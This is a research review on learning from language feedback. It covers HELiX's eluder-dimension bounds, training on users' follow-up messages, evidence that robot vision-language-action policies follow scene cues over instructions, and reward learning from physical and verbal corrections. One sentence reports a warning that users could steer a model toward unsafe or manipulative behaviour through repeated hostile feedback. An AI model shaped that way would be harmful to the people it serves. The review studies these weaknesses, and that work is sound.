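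Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension to measure how hard a problem is. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action could still reveal something new about the rewards. An action could do so if two hypotheses can both fit the feedback on all the earlier actions and still disagree about its reward. They calculate bounds on this dimension for a solution with L reasoning steps and S options at each step. The last column shows the value of the expression in each bound for ten options and five steps.

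| Feedback on the attempt | Order of the bound | S = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | doesn't grow with S or L |

A lock with five dials, each with ten digits, has the same structure. Someone who learns only that the lock stayed shut may have to try all 100,000 combinations. If she learns which dial is the first wrong one, she can work through the digits on that dial before moving on to the next. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they describe how the number of trials grows rather than the number itself.

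Some of this saving does not depend on language. A count of the correct steps before the first mistake would give the same information as a sentence naming the first wrong step. The result shows that detailed feedback is more useful than a right-or-wrong signal, and critiques are one convenient source of that detail.

Xu and colleagues turn this theory into an algorithm called HELiX. After each round of feedback, it keeps the hypotheses that fit the evidence well. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it is optimistic and takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis allows. They prove that total regret over T actions grows no faster than roughly

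T^(3/4) × √d,

where d is the transfer eluder dimension, leaving out factors that include the size of the hypothesis set. The bound on regret per action therefore shrinks as the agent gains experience, though slowly, since halving it takes sixteen times as many actions. The bound improves if the verifier's penalty has a more specific form, such as a squared error.

The practical version of HELiX uses a language model to suggest hypotheses, choose the best action under each, and score every action under every hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it generally earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than an agent that formed one hypothesis and acted on it, and it also beat a version that never checked whether the hypotheses agreed. In both games the hidden fact is the layout of a board, which is much simpler than a person's tastes.

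### What the guarantee assumes

HELiX's guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be in the set. Suppose the viewer chooses films by director, but every hypothesis concerns genre or age. HELiX keeps the hypotheses with the lowest average penalty, so it may end up with the least bad explanation without warning that all of them are wrong.

The feedback must also be unbiased, which means that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other. Occasional mistakes don't violate this condition, but a polite viewer who praises every recommendation might, and more of that praise would only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

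Finally, the agent must be able to interpret the feedback. If the verifier took "dated" to be a complaint about the plot, it could discard the correct hypothesis. The agent also needs the reward that each hypothesis implies for each action. Otherwise it could describe the viewer's tastes correctly and still recommend the wrong film. Xu and colleagues say that their results hold despite small errors in the verifier and in these rewards, but they leave open whether current language models are accurate enough.

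These assumptions show that this approach has much in common with preference inference. A hypothesis about a viewer's tastes is a reward function in words, and the verifier, much like a speaker model, links what someone might want to what she would say. Scheurer and colleagues' method also contains a reward. They derive it from a target distribution in which better summaries are more likely, using the same exponential formula as the noisy-choice rule. They estimate the reward as the language model's probability that a revision incorporates the critique.

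### Correct answers and personal preferences

Most of the evidence for training on critiques concerns correctness. If a program crashes or a proof contains an error, almost everyone wants the same thing fixed, and a test can often confirm the repair. But whether an email is too formal depends on who is writing and to whom. Even the summary annotators mostly dealt with qualities any reader would want, such as accuracy and coverage.

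In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) come closer to learning what a person wants by applying self-distillation to users' next messages in ordinary conversations. For example, one user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and replies, "I said YES or NO only." The teacher then re-scores the original answer with that reply in its context. If the next message is on a new subject, the teacher's probabilities hardly change, so the model learns little from it.

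The researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With randomly selected conversations, the gains were about half as large, and performance on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly. The model got modestly better at doing what users want on average, but these results don't show that it learned any one person's preferences.

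To study individual preferences, the researchers simulated users, one of whom liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 of this user's replies, the trained model's summaries beat the untrained version's in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 replies, in more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model adapted. It summarised new posts each time, so it was applying what it had learned to new material. But another language model both wrote the user's replies and judged the summaries, and real people are less consistent.

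Kleine Buening and colleagues also show how this training relates to a reward function. Under idealised assumptions,

log π(answer | request, reply) − log π(answer | request) = r(request, answer) − log Z,

where r is the user's hidden reward and Z is a normalising term. Training on the left-hand side therefore implicitly raises the user's reward, without anyone writing that reward down. This saves developers a step, but it leaves the user with no profile to read or correct. If she asks for one work email in a more formal tone, training discourages words such as "Hey". She can't check whether the model has concluded that she wants formality only at work, and verbal feedback can spread to unrelated requests.

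Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that a user could deliberately steer a model trained this way towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour by sending repeated follow-up messages, because the training signal doesn't distinguish helpful feedback from hostile feedback.

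## Do robot policies act on the words or on the scene?

When a user complains to a language model, the model has to use the words of the complaint, because nothing else in the conversation may reveal what went wrong. A robot can also use its camera images. If they show a mug beside an open drawer, and every similar scene in its training data came with the instruction to put the mug in the drawer, the robot can put it there without using the words. Nobody would notice until they asked it to do something else with the mug.

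The case for mapping language to actions assumes that the instruction determines what the robot does. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on vision-language-action models (VLAs).

### How the scene can give away the task

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use information theory to explain the problem. Let H(instruction | scene) be the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. The information that instructions and actions share, beyond what the scene already reveals, is

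I(instruction; action | scene) = H(instruction | scene) − H(instruction | action, scene).

The last term can't be negative, so the shared information can't exceed H(instruction | scene). If ten tasks are equally common in a scene, the limit is about 3.3 bits. If one task accounts for 95% of the demonstrations and another for 5%, it is about 0.29 bits, and if every demonstration in the scene is of the same task, it is zero. The limit is close to zero in many robot datasets, because operators usually set up a scene and repeat one task in it.

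This bound describes the training data. A policy, especially one built on a pretrained language model, could still respond to words, but ignoring them would barely hurt its performance in training.

To see how much the words contributed, Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and another without them. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks, the policy without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the policy with them. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. Each scene has one task in three of the groups, while ten tasks share a scene in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal.

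Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, instead tested already trained policies without the instruction. The table gives success rates from both studies. The first two rows come from Lian and colleagues.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
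| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0, with instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| π0, instruction removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |
| π0.5, with instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, instruction removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |

On LIBERO-Goal, no policy succeeded more than about 10% of the time without an instruction, which is what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. On the other groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without the instruction as with it. π0 did badly on every group without it, which could mean that π0 relies more on words, or that an empty instruction is unfamiliar input that disrupts it.

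*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also removed OpenVLA-OFT's instructions but reported a significant drop in performance only on the long tasks. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal. The 10.0% seems more plausible, since a robot can't know which of ten tasks to do without an instruction.

Lian and colleagues also trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two varied collections of real robot demonstrations. The policy without instructions reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary one. They take these errors as a sign that visual shortcuts exist even in varied data, but the error was over 60% higher without instructions, so the instructions did help to predict the actions. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training data, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary one succeeded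 55.2% of the time. The ordinary policy therefore probably used the words to some extent.

### Asking for a different task in a familiar scene

Removing an instruction shows whether a policy needs one, but a user is more likely to give the robot a new instruction than none. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks in LIBERO scenes, to test this case. Each task is possible in its scene but was rare or absent there during training. For example, the robot may have to pick up an object that was previously only part of the background.

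| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the training task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Lack of practice might explain why a robot fails these tasks, but not why it so often completes the old task instead. The researchers also removed the training task's object from the scene and left the instructions unchanged. In the group of tasks they tested, average success doubled from 20% to 40%, and the share of trials in which the robot touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The old object's presence had caused the robot to fail at tasks it could do. The remaining failures may reflect a lack of skill.

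Fei and colleagues found the same behaviour when they changed the instruction "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the recordings they examined, the robot still went for its original target.

Some policies don't respond much to the scene either. In *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a robot told to pick up the salad dressing still reached for the usual spot and grasped at the air after the researchers had removed the bottle. When they moved the target object, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed every time beyond roughly 0.4 units. The standard LIBERO test doesn't reveal this, because it repeats the training tasks with only tiny changes in where objects start. A high score may mean the robot has memorised a movement and needs the cameras mainly to recognise when to perform it.

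### Why the paraphrase tests seem to disagree

Fei and colleagues describe VLAs as largely insensitive to language, but found that rewording instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points. Rewording should not harm a policy that ignores words. The drop was large, though it was the second smallest among seven kinds of change, and it varied widely between models. OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points, while the older OpenVLA lost 49.7.

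Zhou and colleagues report evidence for both answers. Replacing the salad-dressing instruction with "xxx" left the robot's path nearly unchanged, but they also call the models severely sensitive to small changes in wording. Yin and Zhang report drops of 33.2 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 51.9 points for the smaller VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark made entirely of reworded instructions.

The choice of scenes probably explains much of the disagreement. LIBERO-Para uses the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, where the robot needs the instruction to know what to do. LIBERO-Plus covers all four groups of LIBERO tasks, and in three of them a robot can ignore a reworded instruction and still succeed. OpenVLA-OFT's performance dropped about twice as much on LIBERO-Para as on LIBERO-Plus. A robot that fails on a paraphrase may therefore use the words more than one that succeeds, but rely on familiar phrasing.

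Yin and Zhang's measurements support this. They compared the movement a policy produced for a paraphrase with the movements it produced for the ten original instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the correct task 94% of the time for π0.5 and 68% for VLA-Adapter, compared with 10% by chance. The policies usually identified the right task but carried it out less accurately. In one test, VLA-Adapter's success rose from 60% to 96% when they replaced its internal representation of the paraphrase with that of the original instruction just before the last stage of action generation.

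They also gave their modified version of π0.5 an instruction for a different LIBERO-Goal task, and its success at the original task fell from 75.6% to 2.9%. But on LIBERO-CF, π0.5 kept doing the original task 60.9% of the time. The comparison isn't exact because the two versions of the model differ, but it fits the information bound, since π0.5 followed the words in a scene where its training had made them necessary.

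Scores on paraphrases are therefore hard to interpret on their own. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model, ABot-M0, succeeded on 83.9% of the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, but cautions that such results don't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a version of NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 succeeded about 61% of the time however strongly the instruction was paraphrased, which could mean either that it understood the paraphrases or that it ignored them. The text did have some effect, since success fell from 61% to 42.5% as typing errors became more severe.

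Some of the paraphrases are also odd. To ask for a plate to be pushed, one rewrite in LIBERO-Plus tells the robot to "propel the flat surface used for holding food", an instruction that might make a person hesitate too. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a second language model to check that each rewrite keeps the original objects, positions and goal.

Coping with new wording is also a different skill from coping with new images. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found success rates of 51% to 82% on LIBERO-Para. The model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus, where most of the changes are visual, ranked only fourth on LIBERO-Para.

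### Training a policy to depend on its instructions

Lian and colleagues propose a training objective that rewards a policy for choosing actions that it wouldn't have chosen from the scene alone:

log [π(action | scene, instruction) / p(action | scene)].

The numerator is the policy's probability for an action when it has the instruction, and the denominator is the probability without it. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the value is log 3, or about 1.1. If both are 0.6, the instruction made no difference and the value is zero. By Bayes' rule, the expression also equals

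log p(instruction | action, scene) − log p(instruction | scene),

which is how much easier it becomes to guess the instruction after seeing the action.

LangForce estimates both probabilities with one network. It adds 64 learned tokens and passes only their contents to the part of the network that generates movements. The language model reads from left to right, so the tokens can't use the instruction if they come before it. Training runs each example with the tokens before the instruction and again with them after it, and minimises

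0.7 × (action error with words) + 0.3 × (action error without words) − 0.1 × R.

R measures how much better the model predicts the instruction from the image and the tokens than from the image alone. In practice, though, R uses the tokens that came before the instruction. They contain only visual information, so in principle they can't reveal anything about the instruction that the image doesn't. The version used in practice only loosely approximates the derived objective, and its success doesn't directly confirm the theory.

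In SimplerEnv, LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The new tokens alone raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the training objective. With a real arm trained on four vegetables in the same scene, success rose from 59% to 81%. In 9 of 30 trials, the arm also picked up a block of a colour absent from its demonstrations, while the original policy did so in 2 of 30. All the tasks were simple pick-and-place.

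Fang and colleagues change the policy's output instead:

action = action without words + ω × (action with words − action without words).

Suppose a robot would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 6 cm to the left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 4 cm to the right, but the robot still moves toward the familiar object. With ω = 1 the robot moves 6 cm to the left, as usual. Setting ω = 3 triples the shift, so the robot moves 2 cm to the right.

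The method helps only if the words already affect the policy's actions. It raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7%, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 0.4% to 2.1%, when a separate vision-only policy supplied the action without words. Even with the method, π0.5 completed the old task more often than the one in its instruction.

### Instructions about how to do a task

These tests all concern which task the robot performs, but people also tell robots how to perform it, for example by asking them to grasp a carrot by its green end. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions with five VLAs on four SimplerEnv tasks. Two of the models, including LangForce, were trained specifically to follow instructions more closely.

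The researchers collected failed attempts and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a correction for each, based on a video and a timeline of the robot's movements. They checked 50 corrections by hand and found that all were possible to carry out and 44 identified the real cause of the failure.

They then restarted each failed attempt from the same position. In a plain retry, they changed only the random seed, which affects the details of the robot's movements. In another condition, they kept the old seed and added the correction to the instruction. They also tried inverting the correction, for example by replacing "right" with "left" or "before closing" with "after opening". The table shows how many failures turned into successes.

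| Models | Failed attempts | Retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two trained to follow instructions | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Simply retrying recovered more failures than giving good corrections, and for the general models, good corrections were barely better than inverted ones. Only the retries got a new seed, so the comparison with them wasn't quite fair, but the seed doesn't explain the result. When Park and colleagues repeated the corrections with the seed from the retry, good corrections recovered 10.8% of failures across all five models, compared with 10.2% with the old seed and 20.9% for retries. Inverted corrections recovered 10.5%.

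Another control suggests that the policies did not ignore the corrections. The researchers kept the old seed and added a sentence that only asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. This recovered 19.7% of failures, almost twice as many as the corrections did. The content of the corrections was affecting the robots' behaviour, but mostly in unhelpful ways.

The corrections also came before the robot started moving, even when the mistake happened later. This timing wasn't the main problem, since corrections did no better relative to retries when the mistake began at the first step. In a separate test, a vision-language model watched the robot work and gave advice along the way. The general models' success rate fell slightly, from 69.4% to 68.2%, when the advice came only after the vision-language model detected a failure, but it fell to 56.5% when a new instruction came every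 eight steps. Some of that advice may have been wrong.

### What changed when the training text described each movement

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. In BridgeData V2, a single instruction covers a whole demonstration, in which the robot approaches an object, grasps it and carries it away. The instruction can help the model identify the task, but it provides little evidence about how language should change a particular movement.

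To test this, the researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to write a separate instruction for each segment of the existing demonstrations, such as moving down over a spoon and closing the gripper around it. They retrained all five models on these 272,662 instructions and trained control versions in the same way on the original instructions only.

They then compared each robot's path after a correction with its path after the inverted correction. For a correction containing "right", they checked whether the first path lay further to the right than the second. A robot that ignored the difference between the two corrections would pass about half the time.

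| Result, averaged across models | Control | Segment-level instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Moved in the corrected direction | 52.7% | 84.4% |
| Median distance in that direction | 0.15 cm | 1.74 cm |
| Task success without advice | 50.9% | 52.8% |
| Failures recovered by a retry | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Failures recovered by a correction | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Failures recovered by a neutral sentence | 6.3% | 11.8% |

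Before retraining, the models passed 53.5% of the time. LangForce passed 48.0% before retraining and 77.7% with segment-level instructions, so learning to use words to choose a task had not taught it to use them to adjust a movement.

The retrained robots usually moved the right way, but this didn't consistently help them finish the task. Corrections recovered about twice as many failures as they did for the control models. The neutral sentence did too, which suggests that much of the difference may have come from getting used to an extra sentence. The gain over the original models was small, since corrections had already recovered 10.2% of those models' failures. On average, corrections still recovered slightly fewer failures than retries did.

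Park and colleagues suggest that task success is a poor measure of whether a robot follows instructions, partly because earlier work found that robots can often complete these tasks without them. That finding is hard to reconcile with Lian and colleagues' result, where a policy without instructions had near-zero success. They trained that policy without words from the start, which may help explain the difference.

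Park and colleagues therefore created SIMPLER-IN, in which the robot can't tell from the images how it should do the task. In one task, it has to avoid an invisible barrier by approaching a carrot from the side named in the instruction. In the others, it has to grasp a particular end of a carrot or put a spoon on a particular half of a towel. They used a scripted robot to confirm that each task was possible.

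None of the models reliably followed these instructions. Every robot that completed the barrier task passed over the barrier. In the successful attempts at the grasping task, the retrained models chose the correct end 35.3% of the time, and in the towel task they chose the correct half 44.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

The segment-level instructions help explain this. About 84% of them mention a direction of motion, but only 0.004% identify part of an object by its colour and 0.24% mention the near or far part of something. The models appear to have learned the kinds of instructions they saw, without learning to follow instructions in general. This also fits Shi and colleagues' bag-packing robot, which could respond to "move to the left" after training on many short instructions, each paired with a few seconds of movement.

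The study used one robot arm, one simulator and short tasks. The new instructions also changed the content and timing of the text, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

### Tests that need the words

A better test would put the robot in a scene that wasn't in its training data and that allows several tasks. Researchers would first check that the robot has the necessary skills, perhaps by leaving only one possible target in the scene. They would then restore the other objects and give different instructions from the same starting position with the same random seed. If the robot goes to the object named in each instruction, even after they rephrase the instruction, it is using the meaning of the words. To test instructions about how to act, they could ask for a particular grip or route that the robot couldn't infer from the scene.

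Current benchmarks meet only some of these conditions. In LIBERO-Goal, the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do, but the scene is one from training. LIBERO-CF includes unfamiliar objects, which π0.5 touched in only 20.7% of trials when told to. However, the benchmark keeps the familiar layouts and doesn't establish that the robot could handle each object. In SIMPLER-IN, the robot needs the instruction for the details of a task, but the benchmark builds on ordinary SimplerEnv tasks.

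Researchers also disagree about the cause. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks, while Yin and Zhang blame the way VLAs combine images with text. To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same model on equal numbers of demonstrations with one, two or ten tasks per scene, then test it in new scenes. If the training data are the main problem, the robot should follow instructions better when trained on more tasks per scene.

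## Is a correction an order for the moment or evidence about the goal?

A robot that follows a correction exactly still needs a rule for what to do afterwards. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a desk and someone says, "Stay further from the laptop." The speaker may mean only this movement, perhaps because she is about to reach for the keyboard. She may also want the robot to keep its distance from the laptop whenever it carries a liquid, or to keep everything it carries away from electronics.

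The table shows which path the robot would take on later trips if nobody said anything more.

| Later trip | Only this movement | All movements with liquids | All movements near electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea past the laptop | Short path | Wide path | Wide path |
| A book past the laptop | Short path | Short path | Wide path |
| A book past a phone | Short path | Short path | Wide path |

The robot moves away from the laptop now under all three readings, so its immediate response doesn't reveal which one it has adopted.

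### A push as evidence about reward weights

Researchers studied this question for physical corrections before they applied it to speech. Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way for safety, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that a deliberate push is also information. The robot chose its path because that path scored best under its reward function, so if someone pushes it elsewhere, the reward function is probably wrong. A robot that corrects its reward function can apply what it learned in other situations. For example, after a person pushes it closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table.

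The calculation adds a cost for effort to the noisy-choice rule:

P(corrected path | θ) ∝ exp(θ · ΔΦ − λ × effort).

θ holds the person's weights, and ΔΦ is the amount by which the push changes each feature, added up over the path. Effort is the squared distance between the robot's path and the corrected one, and λ sets how reluctant people are to make large corrections. After some approximations, the robot's update is simply

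new weights = old weights + p × ΔΦ,

where p is larger when the robot is less sure of its old weights. Each feature that the push increased gains weight, and each feature that it reduced loses weight.

A push can change several features at once. Moving the mug away from the laptop, for example, may also bring it closer to the person at the desk, and the robot would then infer that she doesn't much mind having hot coffee near her. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They propose updating only the feature that best matches the push, but this can still be the wrong one if a side effect was larger than the intended change.

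A more careful push would still leave some ambiguity. The robot was carrying coffee on both the original and corrected paths, so the push provides no evidence about whether the coffee mattered. A correction compares two paths that start from the same state. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between any two paths can narrow down the weights further.

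### How QuickLAP combines a push with words

People often explain a correction while they make it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the explanation to work out which of the changed features the person cared about. It sends GPT-4o two requests. The first contains the person's words and the change in each feature, and GPT-4o marks each feature as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The second also contains the current weights. For each feature, GPT-4o returns a suggested change in the weight, μ, and its confidence in that suggestion, m, from 0 to 1.

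The program converts the confidence into a variance, which measures how unreliable the words are:

σ² = k² × ((1 − m) / m)².

This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. k is a setting that the designers choose. The program then finds the new weight θ that maximises

θ × ΔΦ − (Λ/2) × (θ − old θ)² − (μ − (θ − old θ))² / (2σ²).

The first term favours weights that explain the push, the second keeps the weight near its old value, and the third pulls the change towards the one GPT-4o suggested. Λ is about 1 for relevant features and a million for irrelevant ones, which hardly move. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update for each feature:

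new θ = old θ + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1).

Suppose the robot has two features, distance from the laptop and distance from the person, each with a weight of 1. A push raises the laptop feature by 0.4 and lowers the person feature by 0.3. The person says, "Stay further from the laptop." GPT-4o marks only the laptop feature as relevant and outputs a suggested increase of 1.2 in its weight, with a confidence of 0.8. With k = 1, σ² is (0.2 / 0.8)², or 0.0625. The laptop feature's weight rises by (0.0625 × 0.4 + 1.2) / 1.0625, which is about 1.15. The person feature's weight changes by less than a millionth.

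If she had said only "Stay away!", GPT-4o might have marked both features as relevant with a confidence of 0.2 and suggested a rise of 0.6 for the laptop and no change for the person. That would make σ² 16, and the push would determine most of the update.

| Feature | Change from the push | Old weight | Push alone | "Stay further from the laptop" | "Stay away!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | +0.4 | 1 | 1.40 | 2.15 | 1.41 |
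| Distance from person | −0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The clear sentence prevents the unintended lesson about the person, and the vague one hardly helps.

Abi Nader and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator where the driver cared most about avoiding traffic cones and other cars. The driver corrected the car four times, using one of six phrases that ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone." The table shows the error in the learned weights, averaged over the phrases. The middle column gives the results when GPT-4o is used only to pick the relevant features.

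| Road scene | Push alone | Push, relevant features only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in error of over 70%. Compared with the push alone, the error fell that much only in the two scenes without other cars. In the other two, it fell by 23% and 35%. Even "Be careful" reduced the average error across the scenes, from 0.514 with the push alone to 0.277. But GPT-4o was given information about what the push had changed, and it interpreted vague phrases much worse without it.

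In these simulations, once GPT-4o had used the push to interpret the words, leaving it out of the update formula made little difference. But when 15 people without expert training corrected the simulated car with a steering wheel, they said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the car's features, and the full method had significantly lower error than either the words-only version or the push alone. Participants also ranked it above both. They found it more understandable and collaborative than the push-only version, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. When one person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, the full method avoided learning the wrong thing from the steering.

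The researchers had shown participants how the car should drive, so the study measured how well people could convey an assigned goal. It didn't test how long they would want a correction of their own to last.

QuickLAP's formula also has no way to limit a lesson to liquids unless the designer adds a feature for that. Suppose the robot later passes the same laptop when nobody is at the desk. The wide path adds 0.4 to the laptop feature but carries a time penalty of 0.6. With the old weight of 1, the robot takes the short path, since 0.4 is less than 0.6. With the new weight of 2.15, the benefit is 0.86, so the robot takes the wide path even if it is carrying a book. The designer could add a second laptop feature that counts only when the robot is carrying a liquid, but the original push would have raised both laptop features by 0.4. The robot would then need the person's words or general knowledge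 about coffee and computers to choose between them.

### "A bit slower than that"

An earlier method, from *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), learns from remarks without needing a push. It treats "a bit slower than that" as a preference for an imagined path over the one the robot has just taken. The method first trains a network on pairs of paths with sentences describing how they differ. The network represents paths and sentences as lists of numbers, so adding the numbers for "slower" to those for a path gives the numbers for a slower version of that path, which the robot never has to carry out. A second network learns a reward function that makes the preference for the imagined path likely under the noisy-choice rule.

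Yang and colleagues also use a simple form of the pragmatic reasoning that Lin and colleagues applied to flight requests. The person asked for a slower movement when she could have asked for a higher one, so they train the reward function to prefer the slower imagined path to those imagined from other remarks.

The same study tested both interpretations of a correction. In one simulated experiment, the robot used each remark only to choose its next path and then forgot it. Its paths improved over 15 remarks but didn't reach the best available, because the robot could get stuck cycling among several good ones. In another experiment, a robot that learned a reward function from all the remarks eventually identified the best path. The experiments didn't compare the two methods directly, but they show the drawback of forgetting earlier remarks when the person's preference stays the same.

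Ten people then taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Giving remarks took 11.3% less time per question than choosing between two paths. Nine people found remarks time-efficient, but only one said the same of choosing between paths. Eight found choosing convenient, compared with six for remarks. Participants' average rating of the robot's best path was lower after the tenth remark than after the fifth, which the researchers suggest may be due to the small sample.

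The method needed hundreds of recorded paths for training and could handle only remarks about objects in that data. Its training also kept the numbers for every remark at about the same overall size, which makes it hard to represent "a bit slower" as a smaller change than "much slower". QuickLAP, a successor, uses a general language model and needs no such recordings.

### Reasons and false associations

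A robot can also learn the wrong lesson from a correction when the thing the person cares about coincides with something else. If the laptop is always on the left side of the desk, a robot corrected for passing too close to it may learn to avoid the left side rather than the laptop, and its behavior will look correct until someone moves the laptop.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses stated reasons to prevent this kind of error. In its example, someone training a robot to pick up a toy box always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The robot could attribute every choice to colour and then choose a small red box over a large blue one. The reason "because the box is larger" would show that the person is choosing by size.

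Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each recorded movement as a list of numbers, φ, and the reason as another list, ψ. It splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder:

aligned part = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) × ψ,

remainder = φ − aligned part.

For example, if φ = (3, 2) and ψ = (1, 0), the aligned part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 2). The program calculates a reward from each part. Training makes the aligned reward higher for the preferred movement. In the stricter of two versions, it also makes the remainder's reward the same for both movements, so the remainder can still contain information about the task but can't account for the person's preference.

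The researchers tested this with simulated tasks in which the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. After training, they swapped the colours and checked how often the reward function still scored the right movement higher. Guessing would give 50%. The columns marked "measurements" used exact data on each cube's size, colour and position. Except in the top row, each model learned from two tasks with opposite colours.

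| Training | Picking, measurements | Placing, measurements | Picking, images | Pushing, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one task | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 61.0% |
| Preferences, two tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |

With the original colours, the two-task model without reasons was right 87.0% of the time on picking from images. Its drop to 16.7% means it had mostly learned to prefer the red cube. The extra-signal method, adapted from Peng and colleagues' work on feature preferences, had the same reasons as ReCouPLe but benefited much less from them, so the robot needs a suitable way to use reasons as well as access to them. People might not have to explain every choice, since ReCouPLe still scored 78.3% on picking from measurements when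 only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

ReCouPLe didn't always beat the model without reasons. With four tasks and exact measurements, its stricter version scored 86.0% on pulling, while that model scored 90.7%. On a new task that involved picking up and placing a puck, ReCouPLe raised accuracy from 54.7% to only 66.3%.

Its success also came partly from the variety of tasks. If the larger cube had always been red, the network could have linked the phrase "the cube is larger" to either size or redness. Training on tasks with opposite colours helped rule out redness. In the laptop example, the robot would also benefit from corrections with the laptop in different places. The reasons were also artificial and always correct, and the tests took place only in simulation.

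*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to demonstrations with a robot carrying a mug near a laptop, a table and a person. If someone demonstrates a path and says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the path with the shortest one and suggests what the demonstrator wanted to avoid. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. GPT-4o then lists which parts of the robot's data matter. During training, the program randomly changes the other parts and penalises the reward function if its score changes. On a real arm, this reduced the gap between the chosen path and the best one by 44.8%, compared with a model that received the instruction but no list. But the data covered only positions and orientations, not what was in the mug, so the robot couldn't have learned a rule that applied only to liquids.

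### Corrections that should expire

None of these experiments includes a correction whose reason later disappears. Supporters of treating corrections as commands can point to many such cases. Someone may tell a robot to slow down because the floor is wet, or to stay away from her laptop because she is on a video call. If the robot permanently changes its weights in response, it will keep moving slowly on a dry floor and taking detours around a closed laptop. A weight of 2.15 contains no record of why it rose, and the person may not connect the robot's behaviour with something she said a week ago.

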